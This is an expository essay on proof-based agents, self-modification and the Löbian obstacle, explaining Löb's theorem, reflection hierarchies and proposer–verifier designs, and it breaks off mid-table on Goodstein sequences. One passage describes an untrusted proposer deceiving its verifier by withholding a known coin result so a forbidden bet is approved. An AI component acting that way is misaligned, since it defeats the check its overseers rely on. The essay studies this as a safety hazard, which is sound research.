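# Proof-based agents and trust in successors: what the setting can and cannot show

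## Formal proof, provability and trust in a successor

A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets a stated condition, for instance that it reaches a goal or at worst changes nothing. Researchers in AI safety use such agents to study self-improvement. Before a proof-based agent writes and runs another program, it must prove that the new program will still pursue the old goal. The original program is called the parent and the new one the successor. In this literature, the parent trusts the successor when it can prove that whatever the successor does will meet the parent's own condition.

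The obvious proof of this runs into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

### Why a parent and a successor

The picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good and his idea of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* summarises it as the idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the machines were far more intelligent than humans. If the chain is long, the goal that matters to everybody else is that of the last machine. Benja Fallenstein, who took part in early work on the Löbian obstacle, gave Muehlhauser (2013) an example in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian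 Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*: a computer whose only goal is to calculate more digits of π has a use for the atoms that humans are made of, and a reason to remove humans who might object.

A program that edits its own code can also be described as a parent and a successor, where the parent is the program before the edit and the successor is the program after it. Treating the edit as a special kind of act causes trouble. In the discussion below Fallenstein (2012), *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky described designs that he and Herreshoff had tried, in which a program recognises its own source code and exempts it from the usual scrutiny. Such a program can approve a copy of itself as a self-modification, but not the same copy assembled out of transistors, because the exemption doesn't extend to objects in the outside world. If both cases are described as a parent and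 a successor, one rule covers them. Yudkowsky also wanted the successor to have more memory and faster processors than the parent, so the parent has to trust it without working out its particular actions in advance. He named this requirement the Vingean principle.

### Why proof

The case for proof rests mostly on how small risks accumulate over many rewrites, and Fallenstein imagined billions of them. If each of a billion rewrites carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the goal, the chance that the goal survives them all is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A 99% chance of success requires the risk per rewrite to be no more than about one in 100 billion, and no test on a sample of cases can give that much confidence. Fallenstein also pointed out that nobody can test beforehand how a rewrite will turn out once the machine is vastly more capable.

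Proofs behave differently over a long chain. If the axioms are true, then everything that follows from them is true, and the ten-billionth theorem is as safe as the first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gave this as the reason for using something like proof: the total probability of catastrophe should not contain a separate, independent contribution from every self-modification. He added that early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, which is a far more deterministic environment than most. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had already made proof the condition for a program to rewrite itself.)

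Another candidate was a martingale, a statistical process that can correlate its failures with one another and so bound the total risk over very long periods. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, said he would try this first. Fallenstein agreed that it allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but thought most steps would still need extreme confidence from some source. Muehlhauser raised a more practical worry, that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human labour. Fallenstein replied that a machine built from scratch might hold its intuitions about code in a form that translates easily into proofs. That is a guess about machines nobody had built, and the worry still applies to any system whose workings don't translate so easily.

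A proof about a program also does not cover the hardware. A cosmic ray can flip a transistor even if the proof is correct. Fallenstein expected a real system to prove how its code would behave on an ideal computer, and then to use probability and error correction for the actual one.

### The 2013 draft and its purpose

Yudkowsky posed the problem in 2011. Muehlhauser's list of open problems from about that time, *So you want to save the world*, cites him as arguing that existing decision theories have trouble with Löb's theorem when an agent considers a radical change to its own decision mechanism. Fallenstein's 2012 post gives the question as Yudkowsky put it in a talk: how can an AI replace itself with a better expected-utility maximiser that accepts as much mathematics as the original? Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the research behind the draft. They refined it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul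 Christiano at a November 2012 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, and again at a second workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky announced an early version of about 20,000 words that June, warning that it had not been reviewed and might contain mathematical errors. A later version dates from October.

The draft's fifth footnote describes the formalism as a crisp toy problem. It is not meant as a design for an AI, or as a claim that the difficulty will stop anyone from building one. Yudkowsky's announcement defends the toy problem with an analogy from chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who couldn't describe the infinite player would be confused about chess itself, and would have no hope of building the finite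 one. He conceded that nobody can be certain the analogy carries over to self-modifying machines.

One commenter on the announcement argued that a self-improving AI might as well be modelled as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. If there are something like 10¹⁰ equally plausible models, the commenter wrote, work on any one of them will almost certainly turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formalisation is useful even when it fails, because people can then state exactly what it cannot do.

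The disagreement depends largely on whether the obstacle is peculiar to logic. Fallenstein thought it wasn't. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results that use self-reference, including Turing's proof that no program can decide whether arbitrary programs halt, and similar arguments apply to naive forms of probabilistic reasoning. These parallels are a decent reason to expect a similar obstacle outside logic, but they provide little evidence about how serious it would be.

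### Formal theories and the numbering of proofs

A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A machine must be able to recognise the axioms and check the steps (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*), so checking a proof takes no insight. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the statement φ.

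Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the next number (x′ is the number after x). Its axioms include x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, along with a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and x′ has it whenever x does, then every number has it. The two addition axioms are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 is 0′, we have 1 + 1 = 1 + 0′ = (1 + 0)′ = 1′ = 2.

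Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is much stronger than PA. It describes sets, and with the axiom of choice added, it suffices for all ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians can build the natural numbers as sets, so ZF proves everything PA proves (after translation) and more, including that PA is free of contradiction.

PA deals only with numbers, but Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that numbers are enough to describe proofs. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The statement "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be coded as a single number using primes, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the statement. A proof is a list of statements, so it can be given a number in the same way. Whether the number m codes a proof of the statement with number n can then be settled by calculation, and PA can prove the right answer in every case. "Some number codes a proof of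 φ in T" is therefore itself a statement of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it □φ, or □_T φ where the theory needs naming. The abbreviation is slightly misleading, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns, because □φ contains φ's code number rather than φ itself.

### True, provable, and provably provable

The statement 1 + 1 = 2 is true, which is a fact about numbers. It is also provable in PA, since the derivation above exists, and this is a fact about PA. PA also proves that the statement is provable, which means there is a second, much longer derivation whose last line is □(1 + 1 = 2). Because all three facts hold here, it's easy to mistake them for a single fact.

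The textbook gives three conditions that □ satisfies when T is PA or any theory that extends it in the usual way:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. T can check the actual proof of φ through its code number.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can carry out the reasoning behind the first condition for itself.

None of them allows the inference from □φ to φ, which a parent needs. The parent may know that its successor will take an action only if it has a proof that the action is safe, and it wants to conclude that the action *is* safe.

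Whether the step is legitimate depends on the theory. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. A theory whose only axiom is 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, because it has no other axiom to contradict, but it isn't sound. To express its own soundness, a theory would need a formula that picks out the true statements of its language, and Alfred Tarski showed that no such formula exists. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, a separate statement □φ → φ for every φ. Some instances are trivial, such as "if 1 + 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 2", which PA proves because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. But the instance for 0 = 1 is not, because PA refutes 0 = 1, so "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the statement that PA is consistent.

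### Gödel's second theorem and nonstandard numbers

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So PA, if it is consistent, does not prove the instance of its soundness schema for 0 = 1. Likewise, if ZF is consistent, neither ZF nor PA, which proves less than ZF, can prove ZF's consistency. The theorem concerns proof within a particular theory and gives no reason to doubt PA, whose consistency ZF proves. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one.

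The theorem also yields an example of a consistent theory that proves a false statement. Let W be PA with the added axiom □_PA(0 = 1), "PA proves that 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, then so is W, because a contradiction in W would give a proof in PA that the new axiom is false. That would be a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so W is unsound. Since W contains all the axioms of PA, it also proves □_W(0 = 1), the statement that W itself proves 0 = 1. W is consistent, so it has no such proof. An agent that reasoned from W and treated □φ as sufficient would be relying on a proof that does not exist.

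W can be wrong about something so concrete without contradicting itself because its axioms can be true of something other than the ordinary numbers. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true, and every consistent theory of this kind has one. The standard model of PA is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and further elements larger than all of them. A trick that Fallenstein borrows in the 2012 post shows why. Add to PA a new symbol K and the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies those, so there is no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore has a model, in which K is larger than every ordinary number.

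W has only nonstandard models. For each ordinary number, PA proves that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so the "proof" that W asserts must be coded by a nonstandard element. An agent that searches for proofs will never find it, because a search finds only ordinary, finite proofs. But a parent that reasons about its successor's proofs in general, without seeing them, has only □φ, and the axioms of PA don't exclude the models in which □(0 = 1) holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ, so the same problem arises for every statement that PA does not prove.

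## Stating the agent's rule and the claim it must prove

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft begins with roughly the simplest world in which a parent program can build a successor. The world is deterministic, and the parent knows all of its laws. Every outcome either meets the goal G or doesn't.Parent and successor reason from the same base theory T, which contains at least Peano arithmetic. T also describes the world, because the agents use it to deduce the effects of their actions.

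### Two rules for acting

An agent's criterion of action is the condition that it must prove before it acts. Suppose for now that the successor can only act on the world and builds nothing further. Let b be any of its possible actions, and write D(b) for "the successor does b". Its rule is:

The successor does b only if T ⊢ D(b) → G.

Because the rule uses "only if", it forbids actions without a proof, but it doesn't oblige the successor to find a proof or to act on one it has found. A successor that searches for a year without finding a proof, and so never acts, hasn't broken its rule.

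If the parent followed the same rule, it would have to prove "if I build the successor, G comes about", which requires proving that the successor will find a suitable action and take it. The parent usually can't determine this. The reason to build the successor is that it is better at searching, and the parent often can't determine whether a search will succeed without doing the search itself.

The draft therefore introduces a null outcome, written ∅, which is the harmless state that holds if an agent does nothing. Write B for "the parent builds the successor" and ∨ for "or". The parent's rule is:

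The parent builds the successor only if T ⊢ B → (∅ ∨ G).

Here ∅ has to describe a world that contains an idle successor. If the parent had to dismantle a hospital's generator to get parts for the successor, the world would not be in a harmless state even if the successor stayed idle, and the parent would need another plan.

The parent's rule works better than the successor's in longer chains. Suppose a grandparent is considering building the parent. The parent will either do nothing, which leaves ∅, or build something after proving that this leads to ∅ or G. If its proofs are true, the result is "∅ or G" in both cases, which is exactly what the grandparent has to prove before it acts. The same reasoning works for a great-grandparent, and so on upwards. The successor's rule can't be passed up the chain this way, because an agent that demands a proof of G before acting may still do nothing.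 Its builder can therefore conclude only "∅ or G", and a builder that also demanded a proof of G couldn't act on that conclusion. So in a long chain, every agent uses "∅ or G" as its criterion for every action, whether writing a number or building a machine.

The drawback is that an agent can satisfy the rule by never doing anything. "∅ or G" protects against harm but does not guarantee that the agent will ever reach the goal.

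### The parent's argument

The parent has the successor's design, so it knows from the code that the successor's motors move only after a proof checker has accepted a proof. The argument that building the successor is safe then goes as follows, where ∀b means "for every action b", ¬ means "not", and □ means "T proves".

1. B → ∀b (D(b) → □(D(b) → G)). If the parent builds the successor, then for anything the successor does, T proves that doing it leads to G. This comes from the design.
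2. B → (∀b ¬D(b) → ∅). If the parent builds the successor and the successor does nothing, the outcome is ∅. This comes from the design and the laws of the world.
3. ∀b (□(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G)). If T proves that an action leads to G, then it does lead to G. This is an assumption.
4. B → ∀b (D(b) → (D(b) → G)). This combines lines 1 and 3.
5. B → ∀b (D(b) → G). This only removes the repetition in line 4.
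6. B → (∅ ∨ G). The successor does either something or nothing. If it does something, line 5 gives G, and if it does nothing, line 2 gives ∅.

Line 6 is the statement the parent's rule requires. The argument is the same for a chain of agents that all use the weaker criterion, except that "∅ ∨ G" replaces G in lines 1, 3, 4 and 5.

Every line except line 3 is routine. The parent can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the code and applying the laws of its world, and the last three lines need only elementary logic. Line 3 is the soundness schema from the previous section, restricted to statements about what the successor's actions lead to. By Löb's theorem, T can't prove this schema in general.

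*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) compares how designers justify a proof-based agent with how that agent must justify its successor. The designers believe that the theorems of T are true, so they believe that an agent which acts only on those theorems will act well. They would like the agent to use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design. But the designers argue from outside T, where they can believe that T is sound, while the agent has to make the whole argument inside T.

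The step also has little to do with self-modification as such. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that may act once it has proved a certain sentence in a formal system S. M programs an assistant to reason in S as well and to alert it when the sentence has a proof. When the alert arrives, M still can't act on it, even though M knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S. The same problem arises when M works alone. It may find a short proof that a proof of the sentence exists, while the proof itself is astronomically long, and the short proof doesn't give it permission to act.

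### The two registers

Suppose the world consists of two memory registers that both start at 0. The goal is for the two numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. If one number is x, the other is 8 − x, so x(8 − x) = 12, and the only solutions are 2 and 6. Reaching the goal pays $20, leaving both registers at 0 pays nothing, and any other result costs $1,000.

With these payoffs, "∅ or G" means the same as "the payoff is at least $0". They also make guessing unattractive, because a parent without a proof would need to be more than 98% confident (1,000/1,020) that its successor would write the right numbers before building it was worth more, on average, than doing nothing.

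Suppose the successor may write any pair of whole numbers, but only after proving that the pair meets the goal. It could write 2 in the first register and 6 in the second, or the other way round. The order depends on how it searches, for example whether it tries small numbers in the first register before large ones. The parent doesn't need to know the order. Whatever pair the successor writes, T proves that its sum is 8 and its product is 12. Given line 3, this is true. If the successor writes nothing, both registers stay at 0. So the payoff is $20 or $0, and the parent can approve the successor.

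The parent doesn't have to know that the numbers will be 2 and 6. Here that only saves it from solving one quadratic equation. But the argument would be the same if the parent had no hope of solving the problem itself, which is when a successor would be worth building.

In an example this small, the parent could avoid line 3 by running the successor's program itself, step by step, and seeing that it writes 2 and then 6. It could then check the sum and the product. T can prove all of this without assuming its own soundness, because the parent has checked the particular action rather than trusted a proof it hasn't seen. But this works only if the parent can do all of the successor's thinking in advance.

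Going through the wrong answers one at a time doesn't help. The parent can easily prove that 3 and 5 would miss the goal, since their product is 15, but this doesn't show that the successor won't write them. The successor will write 3 and 5 if it finds a proof in T that doing so reaches the goal. The parent therefore has to rule out such a proof, which again requires trusting T, even though nobody doubts the arithmetic.

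### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The Vingean principle excludes the step-by-step simulation. It is named after Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer, who pointed out that an author can't work out exactly what a much more intelligent character would do. In the formalism, the parent's proof may mention the successor's actions only inside a general statement, such as "for every action b", as in the argument above. The parent may examine the mechanism that connects the proof checker to the motors and prove something about every action that gets through it, but it may not calculate which action that will be.

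Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this kind of reasoning with Deep Blue, the chess machine. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. This gave them an abstract but well-founded belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Vingean reflection applies the same kind of reasoning to systems very similar to the reasoner, including the reasoner itself. A later report, Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, states the goal that an agent's reasoning about its future versions should be reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

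The comparison with Deep Blue is not exact, because its programmers could watch practice games and correct what they saw, while the parent has only the design to go on. The restriction to general statements also only roughly captures the idea. If the set has one member, a statement about "every action in the set" predicts the action exactly, so the parent could follow the wording and still work out the successor's action itself. The proof should work when the parent can't tell which of many actions the successor will choose.

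### Approving similar agents

The tiling principle requires an agent to approve the construction of agents much like itself, which can then approve similar agents. The name comes from the repeating pattern this produces. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes agents as tiling when they license the construction of similar successors without running into the Gödelian difficulties.

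Near-copies matter even when the purpose is to build something better. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving machine to modify itself regularly and to leave most of its architecture alone most of the time. Somebody who replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, for example, doesn't expect to change anything else. If an agent can't approve a successor that shares its axioms and its goal, it must either change the mathematics it accepts or go without even a repair like this. After thousands of repairs, the changes to its mathematics might matter more than the improvements.

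Tiling is easy to achieve if nothing else is required. An agent with no criterion of action approves every successor, including every copy of itself, and so do the copies. Tiling is worth having only together with the guarantee that each agent's actions lead to ∅ or G. A more recent research proposal, *seeking collaborators*, defines tiling for any set of properties. The set tiles if, when both predecessor and successor have those properties, no self-modification will change them. This definition makes it clearer that the successor may have a different search method, more memory and different hardware, as long as it keeps those properties.

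### Building an agent as an ordinary action

The parent applies the same test to B, the construction of a mind, as it would to building a bridge. This is deliberate, and follows what the draft calls the naturalistic principle: an agent should treat itself as part of the world and judge building another agent as it judges any other action.

Many formal models of intelligence don't meet this requirement. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, interacts with its environment from outside and assumes that its future versions will keep choosing the actions with the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares instead follow a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is part of the environment. In their version, an action specifies both what the machine does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the machine's internal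 state afterwards. Changing its own code is therefore an action, and so is leaving it unchanged. This means the agent can't simply assume that even an unchanged version of itself will choose well.

A tempting alternative is to hard-wire the goal, by writing into the program that it must never alter the part where the goal is stored. The parent would then have nothing to prove about its successor's goal. But a prohibition on internal changes doesn't cover external ones. The draft's objection is that an agent under such a prohibition could build a device in the outside world which then makes the forbidden change. It could also leave its own goal untouched and build a second machine with a different one. Extending the prohibition to cover these cases requires a definition of which objects count as part of the agent, and that gets harder as the machine changes. A new processor starts out as an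 object in the world and ends up as a part of the agent. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system might eventually spread over many computers, none of which plays the role of "the agent" by itself. (The draft does examine a separate rule for self-modification, which makes the proof easy for an agent that can draw this boundary.)

Hard-wiring is also unnecessary if the parent's argument works, since the criterion of action already protects the goal. A successor whose only goal is that the registers add up to 8 might write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000, so the parent can't prove "∅ or G" and won't build it. A successor whose goal is to have 2 in the first register and 6 in the second also has a different goal from the parent's, but any action that achieves it achieves the parent's too, so the parent can safely approve that successor. A ban on changing the goal would reject both successors,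 while the criterion rejects only the first, which could do harm by the parent's standards. The criterion applies to building a successor in the same way as to any other action.

### Proposer and verifier

A proof can be checked mechanically, even if finding it took great ingenuity. The draft therefore divides an agent into an untrusted proposer, which suggests actions and supplies a proof for each, and a trusted verifier, which allows an action only if its proof is valid. If the proposer suggests writing 3 and 5 but supplies a flawed proof, the verifier rejects the action and the registers stay at 0.

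This division helps the parent considerably, because line 1 of its argument, that whatever the successor does has a proof, depends only on the verifier and its connection to the motors. The proposer can be a collection of heuristics that nobody understands, and the parent can replace it with a far more powerful one without proving anything new about how it works. Most of the successor's intelligence would be in the proposer, so most of the improvement could happen there. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for a present-day relative of this arrangement, in which self-modifying programs must supply proofs with their modifications.

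Fallenstein and Soares, who call the proposer a "suggester", use the same division to replace the all-or-nothing goal with degrees of success. Their agent has a fallback policy that specifies a default action for each observation. The suggester receives the observation o and offers an action a, together with a proof that the expected utility of a, given o, is at least as high as that of the default action. If the proof is invalid, or if the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes the default action. The fallback policy serves the same purpose as ∅, but it can be more useful than doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares relate this design to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of a machine that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to provide the benefit, while the verifier and the fallback policy are meant to prevent destruction.

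Suppose the action a rewrites the agent into a new version with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy. The value of the rewrite is then an average over what the new version may observe next:

EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

Here P′(o′) is the probability that the new version observes o′, π′(o′) is the action it then takes, and EU′ gives the expected utility of that action. The first term covers the possibility, marked ∗, that the next step won't consist of an observation and an action, perhaps because someone has interfered with the machine.

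To justify the rewrite, the old version must show that the new version does at least as well as the new fallback policy would, and that the new fallback policy does at least as well as the old one. Suppose that two observations are equally likely, that nothing interferes, and that the new fallback policy is worth 0.4 after one and 0.6 after the other, for an average of 0.5. If the old fallback policy is also worth 0.5, the new one is good enough. Now suppose the new version finds no proof after the first observation, but after the second it proves that an action worth 0.7 is at least as good as the default, and takes it. The average rises to 0.55. The old version doesn't know these figures in advance, but it only needs to know that the new version never does worse than its own fallback.

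The comparison of the two fallback policies concerns the environment, and Soares shows that such conditions hold in causal graphs of a certain structure (diagrams in which arrows mark what affects what). But the claim that the new version does at least as well as its fallback depends on the new version's proofs. On any observation, the new version either takes the default action or has a proof that its choice is at least as good. To conclude that the choice really is at least as good, the old version again has to assume that what the new version proves is true. Replacing a yes-or-no goal with expected utility therefore does not change line 3.

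The division into proposer and verifier is limited because it relies on monotonicity, a special feature of deductive logic. Monotonicity means that adding an axiom to a theory never removes a theorem. A valid proof from true axioms therefore still holds even if the proposer hides other information. The worst a malicious proposer can do is withhold a good action, in which case the agent does nothing.

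With probabilities, unlike with the registers, a proposer can do harm by withholding information. In an example from the draft, an agent may accept a bet if its expected value is at least $20. The bet pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. For a fair coin the expected value is $30, so the agent may accept. If the agent learns that the coin has already landed tails, the expected value falls to $10 and the agent should refuse. A proposer that knows the coin landed tails can omit this and submit the calculation for a fair coin. The verifier will find no mistake, because the calculation is correct for the information it contains, and the agent will accept a bet that its rule forbids.

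Fallenstein and Soares's agent escapes this trick, even though it uses expected utilities, because the proof must be about the observation the agent has actually made. If that observation includes the coin, a calculation that leaves the coin out doesn't prove the required statement. But a proposer that has learned something relevant outside the agent's observation, or has worked out a consequence that the verifier hasn't, can still do damage by withholding information that the agent's probabilities should have reflected.

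## Why the direct proof of safety fails

The parent can establish every line of its argument except line 3, which assumes that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove very little of this assumption.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, traces the theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb's answer covers much more than those sentences. Let T be PA or a theory that extends it in the usual way. The theorem is:

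If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". L refers to itself by describing a calculation that produces its own code number, since it can't quote itself. Let F be the formula "if the sentence you get by writing x into the blank of formula number x is provable, then φ", where x marks the blank, and let f be F's code number. L is the sentence you get by writing f into the blank of F, which is "if the sentence you get by writing f into the blank of formula number f is provable, then φ". Formula number f is F, so the sentence L describes is L itself. T can carry out this calculation, so it proves L ↔ (□L → φ), where ↔ means "if and only if".

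Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T proves line 1, and whatever T proves, it also proves to be provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). Joining a proof of L to the proof in line 2 gives a proof of □L → φ.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). This joins proofs in the same way again.
5. □L → □□L. If L is provable, then T can prove that it is.
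6. □L → □φ. This combines lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ. This is the supposition.
8. □L → φ. This combines lines 6 and 7.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so L follows.
10. □L. T proves line 9, so it proves that L is provable.
11. φ. This combines lines 8 and 10.

Only line 7 uses the supposition. The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox. If we replace provability with truth, L becomes "if this sentence is true, then φ". Line 7 then holds automatically, and the same steps prove any φ. The paradox does not arise in T because, by Tarski's theorem, T has no formula that picks out the true statements of its language.

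Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If T proves that a sentence H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Gödel's second theorem also follows, by letting φ be 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses T's consistency, so if T proved it, T would also prove 0 = 1.

Nothing in the eleven lines requires □ to mean proof. They use only a self-referring sentence and three properties of □, and Ahrenbach points out that standard logics of knowledge have all three. These logics read □φ as "the agent knows φ" and take □φ → φ as an axiom, because nobody can know something false. In S5, the most widely used of them, an agent whose language includes sentences like L therefore knows every statement, contradictions included. A defender of S5 can leave such sentences out of the language. Ahrenbach objects that humans do reason about them, and in any case a parent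 that uses arithmetic can't leave them out, because arithmetic is enough to construct L. (Whether an agent that reasons with probabilities faces the same difficulty is a separate question.)

### The gap in the parent's argument

In the example with two registers, let b be the action of writing 3 and 5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the instance of line 3 for b, "if T proves D(b) → G, then D(b) → G", only if it can also prove D(b) → G. Since this pair misses the goal, T would have to prove in advance that the successor never writes it, and do the same for every other wrong pair.

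The right pairs cause no difficulty, because T can prove D(b) → G for them directly.

Assuming B, that the parent builds the successor, doesn't help the parent prove line 3. The successor can act only if it exists, so D(b) already implies B, and adding B as a condition does not weaken the claim.

A parent that reasons from T cannot prove the soundness schema for T, so it cannot approve a successor that acts on whatever proofs it finds in T. This is called the Löbian obstacle. The successor may still be safe, and a parent with suitable extra axioms would approve it without any change to its code.

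### Accepting a particular proof

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a parent from accepting a specific proof that it can check. Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, explains why PA proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ" for any particular number t. A finite calculation settles whether t codes such a proof. If it does, PA proves φ by that same proof, and therefore proves the conditional. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows because its first half is false.

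PA therefore proves "if t codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each particular number t. But it proves the general statement "for every t, if t codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is equivalent to □φ → φ, only if it proves φ. So a parent can accept any proof its successor finds, but only after seeing it.

It matters whether the parent has checked the proof itself. Suppose it hasn't checked t, but knows that PA proves that t is a proof of φ. Nogina shows that a general principle allowing the parent to conclude φ from this is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. If the parent knows only that PA proves that PA proves that t is a proof of φ, it needs a still stronger principle. The full soundness schema is stronger than all of these principles.

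The parent could build a successor that searches for proofs and sends each one back for approval. This would help, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. But every later machine would depend on the original parent's proof checker, and the parent could never let a faster machine do the checking. The plan also fails when a proof is too long for the parent to check, which may be when the parent needs help.

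### The descent from T+3

Since T can't prove its own soundness, an obvious response is to give the parent a stronger theory than the successor's. The soundness schema needs a small improvement first. Line 3 is a single statement about every action b, and there are infinitely many pairs of numbers that the successor might write. A schema with a separate statement for each sentence covers every pair individually but doesn't provide the general statement. Logicians therefore use a version with a variable, called uniform reflection:

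∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)), for every formula φ with a blank for a number.

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives this definition and the standard way of repeating it. T+1 is T plus this schema for T, T+2 is T+1 plus the schema for T+1, and so on.

A parent that reasons from T+1 has line 3 as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that reasons from T. In the same way, an agent that uses T+3 can build one that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. The sequence ends with this last agent, which can still write in the registers but can't approve another agent that uses T, even an exact copy of itself.

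If T is PA, one more step is possible, to the much weaker theory of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA deals with calculations whose loops have a length fixed in advance, and it allows induction only for properties that such calculations can check. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) cites a 1968 proof by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that PRA with its own uniform reflection is equivalent to PA. In the notation used here, PA is PRA+1. An agent that uses PA can therefore trust one that uses PRA, but that single step gives up everything that PA can prove and PRA cannot.

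Another option is to combine all the finite levels into T+ω, the theory whose axioms are those of T, T+1, T+2 and so on. T+ω proves the soundness schema for each T+n, because that schema is among the axioms of T+(n+1). But it can't prove the schema for T+ω itself, again by Löb's theorem. A parent that uses T+ω must therefore choose a finite level for its first successor, and however high that level is, it limits the number of further steps. The parent also can't let the successor use whichever level it turns out to need, since a successor with that permission would be using T+ω.

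A designer could start at T+10¹², which would allow a trillion constructions, more than the billions of rewrites that Fallenstein imagined, so the limit might never matter in practice. It is still odd, because replacing a sorting routine uses up a level just as a complete redesign does, and a machine that has used its last level can't approve even a trivial repair to itself.

The levels also continue past ω, to T+(ω+1) and beyond, labelled by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past all the finite ones. Feferman proved in 1962 that PA, if extended far enough in this way, proves every true statement of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives two new proofs of this and contrasts it with Turing's earlier construction, which used the version of the schema without the variable. Turing's construction reaches every true statement of the form "every number has property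 P", where a calculation can check whether any given number has P.

Feferman's theorem does not provide a way out, because it relies on peculiar descriptions of the ordinals that encode whether the statements in question are true. Only someone who already knows which statements are true can pick out the right descriptions, so *On the hierarchy of natural theories* attaches limited epistemic significance to the result. Higher levels would not stop the descent either, because each successor in the chain needs a lower ordinal than its parent, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

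### Goodstein sequences and the strength that is lost

Each step down loses at least one theorem, because T+1 proves that T is consistent and T doesn't. The draft uses the Goodstein sequences, an example about ordinary numbers, to answer the possible objection that consistency statements matter only in logic and that a machine doing practical work wouldn't need them.

Take a number and write it in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue until you reach 0. If you start with 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If you start with 4, it begins as follows:

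| Base | Number | Number written in its base | Base replaced by ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
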